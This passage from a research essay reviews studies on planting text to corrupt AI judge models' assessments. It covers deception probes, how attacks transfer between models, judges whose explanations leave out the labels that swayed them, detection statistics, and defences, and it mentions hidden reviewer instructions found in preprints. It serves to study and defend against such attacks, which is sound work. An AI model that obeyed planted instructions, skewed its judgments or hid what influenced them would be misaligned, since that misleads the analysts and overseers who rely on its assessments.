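They also separated truth from obedience to instructions. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, but the correct answer broke the formatting rule while the wrong one followed it. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that a probe ranked every true answer above every false one, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

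| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
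| More such statements, plus true answers that break instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since they designed its training examples to separate truth from obedience. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training examples included no characters. Most of the older probes had apparently learned to use obedience as a sign of truth. This matters for judgment corruption because a model can obey a user by giving a wrong assessment. When Allen and Peterson's users asked for evidence that mergers don't raise prices, a model that shrank its estimate was giving them what they wanted, and a probe that relied on obedience might have rated its answer as honest.

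A probe that detects one kind of deception can also miss another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. A standard probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was prompted to lie, but 0.374 on known facts that the model misstated under pressure. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure raised the second score to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The researchers also trained a separate probe on part of each set and tested it on the rest. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The model's activations thus contained the information needed to detect deception in nearly every set, but no single direction captured it across all of them.

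*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) offers a more exact explanation for reversals. It uses a game in which a model knows a secret, either 0 or 1, and should tell it to an ally but give a rival the other value. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could have learned either. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe that learned the required answer will look like a truth probe that has reversed.

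In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been rewarded in training for lying to rivals, a last-layer probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones, so its readings were almost completely reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret, so it may have been detecting information copied from the prompt rather than anything like a belief. The result still shows that a reversed probe doesn't prove the true answer has disappeared from the model.

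### A role or a belief

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that their model came to believe in chakras. They think the direction more likely follows the role the model is playing. In another of their scripts, two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious, and the direction swung back and forth as the speaker changed, which would be odd if it tracked belief. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakras script in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved part of the way back.

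In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this distinction with 15 historical characters. They gave models a description of a character or up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, or trained them on 300 answers in character. They then probed the models on claims the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as Darwin's supposed belief in an ether that carries light.

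Training Llama 3.3 70B on a character moved the character's false claims by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When an objector said that many experts disagreed, the trained model defended its false claims 14.2% of the time and its true ones 64.9% of the time. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. By contrast, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers until it became broadly malicious moved false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. In a wider test, it defended 56% of the false statements. It reasoned from them 82% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the models trained on characters. Some changes therefore go deeper than playing a role, but in these experiments they came from training, which an outsider who can only plant text doesn't control.

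These small shifts seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. One difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues described who the character was, while the chakras script had the model spend several turns asserting claims about the subject of the later questions. The studies also differed in their models and in the material used to train the probes, so the cause of the discrepancy remains uncertain.

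Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe makes the reversal harder to explain. It scored at least 0.9 on all three of their models, including Gemma 3 27B, the model whose factuality direction reversed. Both teams had included examples where the instructions called for a wrong answer. But von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and leave long conversations to future work. Running their probe on the chakras script would show whether some part of Gemma's activations still represents the correct answers as true.

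The analyst who reads the model's assessment gets the wrong figure in either case, but the distinction affects how easily someone could undo the error. If the model is only playing a role, challenging it or changing the speaker may bring back the right answer, and a well-trained probe may find it. If the model has changed what it treats as true, its answers to follow-up questions are more likely to support the error.

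### What instability means for an attack

The analysts' conversation would be about the factory, so questions about it are more like the questions that reversed than the general facts that held. The closest thing to a test of a fixed target is another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, who steered the model just before it answered. On questions about chakras, their vector pushed the model towards "yes" when there was no conversation, but towards "no" after the chakras script. On the consciousness questions, the vector had much the same effect before and after the conversation. An adversary therefore can't tell from a direction's effect on short questions whether it will help or backfire in the deployed context.

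Someone with the weights can reduce this risk. Jayabahu's results suggest fitting the direction on contexts where the true answer differs from the expected one, and Yamamura and Ganguli averaged theirs over two essay questions and two prompts before finding text that worked on others. Some of the apparent instability may also come from the measurement. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each of 14 prompts, the scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single fixed probe never scored below 0.875. Even so, the adversary has to guess the deployed context, and none of these researchers tested whether text aimed at a truth direction keeps its effect as a conversation develops.

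The reversals also show that ordinary language can change a model's answers on one subject, along with the internal state that had marked them as true. Writing the chakras script required neither the model's weights nor a search. Afterwards, the model got every question about chakras wrong but still answered 95% of general questions correctly, so a deployer who checked it with general questions would have noticed little wrong.

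This is of limited help to an outsider, because the strong effects came from scripts that contained the model's own replies, which someone who plants a report can't write. Fiction had a weak effect, but a report isn't fiction and may have a stronger one. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, used documents, including fact-checks and descriptions of companies. They told four models to support or refute a statement and took the difference between the two activations as the statement's truth vector. Adding a document changed the vector's direction, and documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed it more than documents that agreed. But swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse the vectors both with and without the document, leaving the angle between them the same. The angles may therefore reflect a change in how the model responds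 to an instruction rather than in what the model treats as true.

A planted report might have a stronger effect if the model repeated the report's claims in an early answer and the analyst built on that answer over several turns. The conversation would then resemble the scripts that reversed Gemma's factuality direction. None of these studies tested that sequence.

A better lie detector would help only with some corrupted judgments. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, so each lie contradicted information the model demonstrably had. A model has no such information about the factory before it reads the reports. If a planted report leads it to conclude that the factory makes missile parts, its estimate of 60% contradicts no information it had before, and even a perfect detector of this kind would find no lie.

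## Would the corruption survive in a deployed system, and would anyone notice?

An adversary who has tested a report on a stolen copy of the model still needs the report to work on the analysts' system, where other people choose the question and supply most of the other reports. The analysts must also fail to notice that the judgment has been corrupted. Experiments on judge models provide evidence on both points, though most used short tasks and models that are now at least a generation old.

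### Transfer between models

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how often an attack text that worked on one judge model also worked on another. The judges were three open models (two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.2 3B) and two models they class as frontier models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They rated answers, compared them or reviewed code. An attack counted as successful if it changed a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison.

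| Attack | Open models, direct | One open model to another | Frontier models, direct | Open model to frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 61.4% | 62.6% | 31.1% | 28.7% |
| Obscure words, then an instruction | 50.6% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| Instruction blended into relevant text | 61.0% | 61.0% | 39.9% | 32.5% |
| Text revised by an automated search | 68.1% | 58.3% | 44.3% | 35.2% |

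Attacks transferred between open models succeeded 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, while those transferred from open to frontier models succeeded only 22.4% to 35.2% of the time. Most of this gap reflects the frontier models' greater resistance, since direct attacks on them did only somewhat better. The change of model accounts for only 2 to 9 points.

The loss was largest for the searched text, which had been adapted to the first judge. The plain instruction was not adapted to any judge, and its loss of 2.4 points is within the margin of error. The real loss may be somewhat larger than these figures, because Maloyan and Namiot transferred only attacks that had already succeeded on the first judge, and a case that is easy to attack on one judge is probably easier than average on the next.

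An adversary who has the target's weights avoids this loss. The copy and the deployed model perform the same calculation, so the same input gives practically the same probabilities. In these tests, the adversary would gain up to 9 points against a frontier model. Having the weights would not make the model less resistant, and a paying customer could have run the same search.

The exact weights matter much more for text tuned with gradients. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two automated jailbreak searches on six open models. Text from a gradient search had a median success rate of 55.0% on the model it was made for and 8.75% on the others. For text from a search that used the model's output probabilities but no gradients, the rates were 19.35% and 15.25%. These attacks sought harmful answers, so the percentages may not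 apply to judgments. They do suggest that stolen weights help most with the most model-specific text, which is also the most likely to fail if the deployed model differs from the stolen copy. The essay-grader attack, which transferred to closed models, was closer to an ordinary instruction.

### What a copy cannot reproduce

The deployer may have changed the model since the theft. Saiyed and colleagues measured the effect of one such change by testing texts made for an unmodified model on a version with a sparse autoencoder inserted. In Gemma-2-9B, the texts succeeded 77.3% of the time without the autoencoder, 13.9% with it at layer 20, and 51.4% with it at layer 35. Further training changes a model differently, and these results don't show how much further training would have the same effect. Huang and Cai's comparison of sibling models points in the same direction, but it concerned where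 models yield to pressure, not whether a planted text keeps working.

The input may also differ. The deployer's standing instructions may tell the model to distrust unsupported claims, or to report a range instead of a single figure. Maloyan and Namiot found that their searched attack succeeded 68.5% of the time when the attacker could alter the judge's instructions, and 53.2% when the attacker could only submit text for assessment, as an outsider with one report would.

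The system must also retrieve the report. In the attacks on data agents described earlier, false facts in database fields often failed because the agents never fetched them. Many systems then split documents into passages, translate them or summarise them before the main model sees the text. A claim such as "the factory ordered missile casings" can survive a summary, but a string of odd tokens probably can't. Akar's German suffix, which probably worked because of its meaning, survived rewriting by another model.

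The attack has to succeed at every step, so the success rates multiply. If the system retrieves the report half the time, the summary keeps the important wording in 80% of those cases, and the model shifts its estimate in 60% of the cases where the wording survives, the attack works 24% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a high success rate in rehearsal can overstate the threat from a single report.

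Even if the planted report arrives intact, its effect depends on the other reports. Suppose the adversary rehearsed with reports that gave an estimate of 30%, but the real ones give 10%. On the Bayesian account, the same shift in log-odds that raised the estimate to 60% in rehearsal would raise it only to 28%, and the analysts would still read "probably not". An adversary who had guessed the other reports correctly, or who could plant several, would be less uncertain of the effect.

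Maloyan and Namiot changed the model but kept the judging tasks much the same, so their figures don't measure the effects of retrieval, rewriting or competing documents. Other experiments have tested these factors, but each varied only one or two of them. A realistic test would take a text from rehearsal, run it through a complete system and record the stage at which it failed.

### Explanations that leave out the influence

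If a corrupted assessment does reach an analyst, the obvious check is to read the model's reasons. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether a model acting as a judge mentions what influenced it when it gives its reasons. They gave six models 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Two invented labels followed each pair, for example that one answer dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. The model had to choose the better answer or story and briefly explain its choice.

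The researchers then swapped the labels and asked the judge again. The answers stayed the same, so a judge that assessed only their quality would choose the same one both times. The researchers measured the shift as the change in how often the judge chose the first answer, and separately counted how many explanations mentioned the label. These examples show that the shift and the number of mentions were only loosely related.

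| Judge | Label | Material | Shift in choices, in points | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual | −3 | 46% |

Across all labels and judges, the average shift was about 18 points on factual answers and 23 on stories, but explanations mentioned the label only 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% for stories. At a rate of 2%, a reviewer would have to read about 35 explanations for an even chance of finding a mention. There were large exceptions, such as Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations of factual choices. But a mention didn't prove that the label had influenced the choice, since the same model often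 mentioned ethnicity when that label hardly affected its choices.

The labels were not attacks, and some could be reasonable evidence. An answer from 1950 may be out of date, and a reader might trust an expert more than an unknown author. Marioriyad and colleagues also asked for concise reasons, which leave room for only one or two factors, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025. But a planted report can carry a false date and false credentials for its author. An analyst who read a fluent explanation about the report's content would not learn that the claimed author had changed the verdict.

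An accurate explanation can also mislead a reviewer. If the model cites a forged invoice as its reason for an estimate of 60%, the explanation correctly states why the model gave that estimate, but the assessment is still wrong. Reading explanations helps mainly when the reviewer checks the cited documents.

### How many checks it takes to notice

Without a suspect document, the deployer can only watch for a change in overall quality. Suppose 10% of the model's yes-or-no verdicts are normally wrong, and an attack raises that to 15%. The deployer checks random samples of verdicts from before and after the suspected date and compares their error rates.

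The standard calculation has two settings. A significance level of 5% means that the comparison raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and a power of 80% means that it detects a real change of this size four times in five. These correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of cases needed in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

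The products 0.10 × 0.90 and 0.15 × 0.85 measure how much the results vary by chance in each period. The denominator is the square of the change, so halving the change roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

Someone has to establish the right answer for each case. A team that checked 20 cases a week would need 34 weeks for each period. If the team already knew from long experience that the normal error rate was 10%, about 315 new cases would be enough, but only if the questions had not become harder since.

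An attack that targets one subject is harder to detect from the overall error rate. Suppose 5% of the questions concern missile factories, and the attack raises the error rate on those from 10% to 60% while the rest stay at 10%. The overall rate rises only to 12.5%, and detecting that increase requires checking about 2,500 cases in each period. Someone who checked only the missile factory questions would need about a dozen, but would first have to suspect that subject.

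### Rerunning the question without the suspect document

Once the deployer suspects a document, it can rerun the same cases with and without that document and compare the model's answers, even if nobody knows the right ones. This compares each case with itself, so differences between cases, such as their difficulty, cancel out. Comparing answers from two periods would mix those differences with the effect of an attack.

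Suppose one suspect source has supplied a document in each of many cases, and its documents turn 5% of the verdicts from "no" to "yes". If the model is otherwise perfectly consistent, every changed verdict moves in the same direction. Six changes would all go the same way by chance only about 3% of the time, and a set of about 160 cases gives an 80% chance of seeing at least six. If random variation also flips 4% of verdicts in each direction, the number of cases needed rises to about 400. That is still fewer than the roughly 1,360 checked cases needed to compare the two periods, and a computer can do most of the work.

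One case is enough to test the factory estimate. If repeated runs on the same material vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, five runs with the report and five without would easily distinguish an average of 60% from one of 30%. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 63 runs of each kind. That many runs might be expensive for a long assessment, but they wouldn't require months of checking.

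If nobody knows which report to suspect, the deployer can remove each of the forty in turn. Running each of these versions and the full set five times takes 205 runs. Testing at a 5% significance level would wrongly flag about two of forty harmless reports, so any flagged report would need a second round of runs.

Even with unlimited computing, the test has two problems. First, removing an honest, important report also changes the estimate, so the test can't distinguish wrongdoing from legitimate influence. A person still has to read the report and decide whether its content justifies the change. Second, an adversary can spread the influence over several documents. With the invented values used earlier to illustrate the Bayesian account, six planted passages would raise the factory estimate from 30% to 59%, and removing one of them would lower it only to 57%. Removing everything from the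 same source at once would reveal more, if the deployer could tell that the passages had a common origin.

### Defences tested on judgments

Some defences try to block the text before it reaches the judge. Maloyan and Namiot tested a check for unusually predictable or unpredictable wording, a filter for phrases that resemble instructions, and a classifier trained on adversarial prompts. Used together, the three missed 18.5% of the plain instructions and 42.1% of the texts found by search. A slanted report that contains no instruction and reads normally would give these defences less to detect.

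Committees of judges did better. When seven models with different architectures voted, the four attacks succeeded 10.2% to 19.3% of the time, compared with 25.3% to 73.8% against individual judges. Stolen weights are also less useful against a committee, because an adversary who has one member's weights would still have to influence enough of the others to change the vote. However, the deployer pays for seven assessments instead of one.

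Defences against sycophancy address a different route, in which the user's own views corrupt the assessment. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured sycophancy by adding opposite hints to the same question, such as "it is certainly the case" and "it is certainly not the case". Their score is

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers after a hint towards yes / share of "yes" answers after a hint towards no)

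A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time after one hint and 20% after the other scores 0.6, and one that ignores the hints scores 0. The hints contain no evidence, so a change in the answer can't be a reasonable response to new facts.

The defence is counterfactual questioning. The model gets ten worked examples, then works through five steps: it identifies what the user has suggested, considers the answer under the opposite suggestion, reasons from general knowledge, states its answer ignoring the user, and gives a final verdict. On questions from debate websites with strongly worded hints, this reduced the score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 1.40 to 0.02, and for Llama 4 Scout from 0.56 to 0.06. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist the hints, became biased further against them and scored −0.374.

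A simple instruction not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made Llama more sycophantic. The five steps worked better, but the undefended models had to answer in a single token, so some of the improvement may have come from having room to reason. Bhalla and Gligorić checked that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence with the defence in place. The defence requires a longer prompt and a longer answer for every question.

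This defence fits the case of the analyst who mentions her suspicions about the factory, but it does not directly address a planted report, which is presented as evidence instead of opinion. Removing report 17 and asking again is a more reliable test than asking the model what it would conclude without the report, because the model would answer that question with the report still in its context.

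Another approach is to have a different model review the first one's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B answer exam questions that contained one of four misleading cues: a claimed majority opinion, an expert endorsement, an irrelevant remark or the user's own preference. An auditor model then received the question, the reasoning and the answer, with no warning to expect bias, and gave the final verdict.

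Without an audit, 80.5% of the answers were right. Accuracy was 82.4% when GPT-4o audited every answer, but with about 400 test questions, that difference could easily be chance. Accuracy reached 88.4% when the researchers chose the auditor by type of cue, using GLM-5 for the user's preferences and GPT-4o for the other three types. To choose an auditor this way, the deployer has to know which bias to expect, and an adversary would try to prevent that.

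A poorly chosen auditor made the answers much less accurate. On questions with a claimed majority opinion, Qwen answered 83.0% correctly by itself, but only 40.0% with Kimi-K2.5 as the auditor. Kimi scored 87.5% when it answered those questions itself, so a model can resist a cue and still correct another model badly. Kimi alone averaged about 88.6% across the four cues, roughly the same as the best auditing scheme. A deployer who was free to change models could therefore have obtained a similar result without an audit, which roughly doubles the response time. However, Wang and colleagues designed the method for deployers who can't replace their judge.

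The auditor also reads the misleading text. An audit helps if the text depends on a quirk of the first model, as gradient-tuned text often does. It helps less if the text misleads through its ordinary meaning, because such texts misled other judges almost as well as the original one.

### Defences tested only on jailbreaks

Two defences work on activations. The first inserts a sparse autoencoder, which replaces the activation at one layer with a reconstruction that later layers use. The autoencoder keeps only a limited number of features, so it discards some of the small variations that an attack can exploit. This makes the model harder to attack directly, and it also reduced the success of transferred texts in the experiment described above.

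Saiyed and colleagues let the attackers search on the modified models, so the defence did not depend on secrecy. The median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for the gradient search and from 19.35% to 9.7% for the other search. The measured effect on ready-made jailbreak prompts depended on which classifier judged the answers. The rate of harmful answers fell from 23.2% to 16.0% under one classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% under another, and the second fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The defence may therefore do little against ordinary persuasive text, which is the more likely threat to an assessment.

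The side effects depended on where the autoencoder was inserted. At an early layer of Gemma-2-9B, it blocked nearly all transferred attacks, but the model then answered 12.2% of harmful requests even with no attack. Middle layers gave a better compromise. The jailbreak tests don't measure the side effect that would matter in an analytic deployment, where the reconstruction might discard a detail, such as a qualification or a date, on which the estimate depends.

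The other defence measures how a text has changed the model's internal state and counteracts the change. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts from matching stories that language models wrote about each pair. They compared activations just before the model answered a harmful request, with and without a gradient-tuned suffix. The suffixes were unreadable, but they moved the activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. A monitor could in principle detect this shift before the model began its answer.

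Steering against the directions that had moved reduced a score for harmful answers from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen3-8B, and from 0.340 to 0.201 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with random directions of the same size reduced the scores to 0.377 and 0.332. So some of the effect in Qwen came from simply disturbing the model, but most depended on the chosen directions. On harmless requests, the models refused for safety reasons at most 0.6% of the time.

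The method would be harder to apply to a corrupted judgment. A shift towards "harmful content generation" is a warning sign in almost any setting, but genuine evidence should also produce a shift towards "this factory makes missile parts". Steering against that shift would bias the model the other way. A rise in sycophancy would be more suspicious, but it can occur without an attack. When Scherbakov and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B coding tasks that it could not complete, its readings for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose each time it ran the tests. They also warn that a strong reading may come from a related concept. Because of this, and because truth probes are unstable across contexts, such readings are more useful for choosing which cases to rerun than for deciding which answers to reject.

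### Attempts outside the laboratory

People have tried to corrupt models' judgments outside research experiments, using text. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research preprints, from authors at 14 institutions, contained instructions for AI reviewers to give positive reviews. The instructions were hidden from human readers in white text or tiny letters. The discovery did not establish that any model had obeyed them or that any paper had benefited.

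A contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, provides a staged example. Entrants wrote short essays meant to make a panel of judge models disagree about their quality. According to Maloyan and Namiot, the winning entry combined a string of obscure words with an instruction to return a particular score. In their own tests, adding obscure words to a plain instruction made it less effective on all five judges, so the winner's obscure words may have been unnecessary, at least for raising a single judge's score.

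Neither method required knowledge of activations. The attacks that did use a model's internals, such as the search for text that the essay grader would score highly, were experiments by researchers who published their methods. Covert use of the same technique would be hard to identify. Gibberish might suggest a gradient search, but a fluent report would look the same whether its author had consulted a model's activations, tested it on a commercial service or written it well. Evidence that someone had used stolen weights would more likely come from the theft or the adversary's records than from the planted text.
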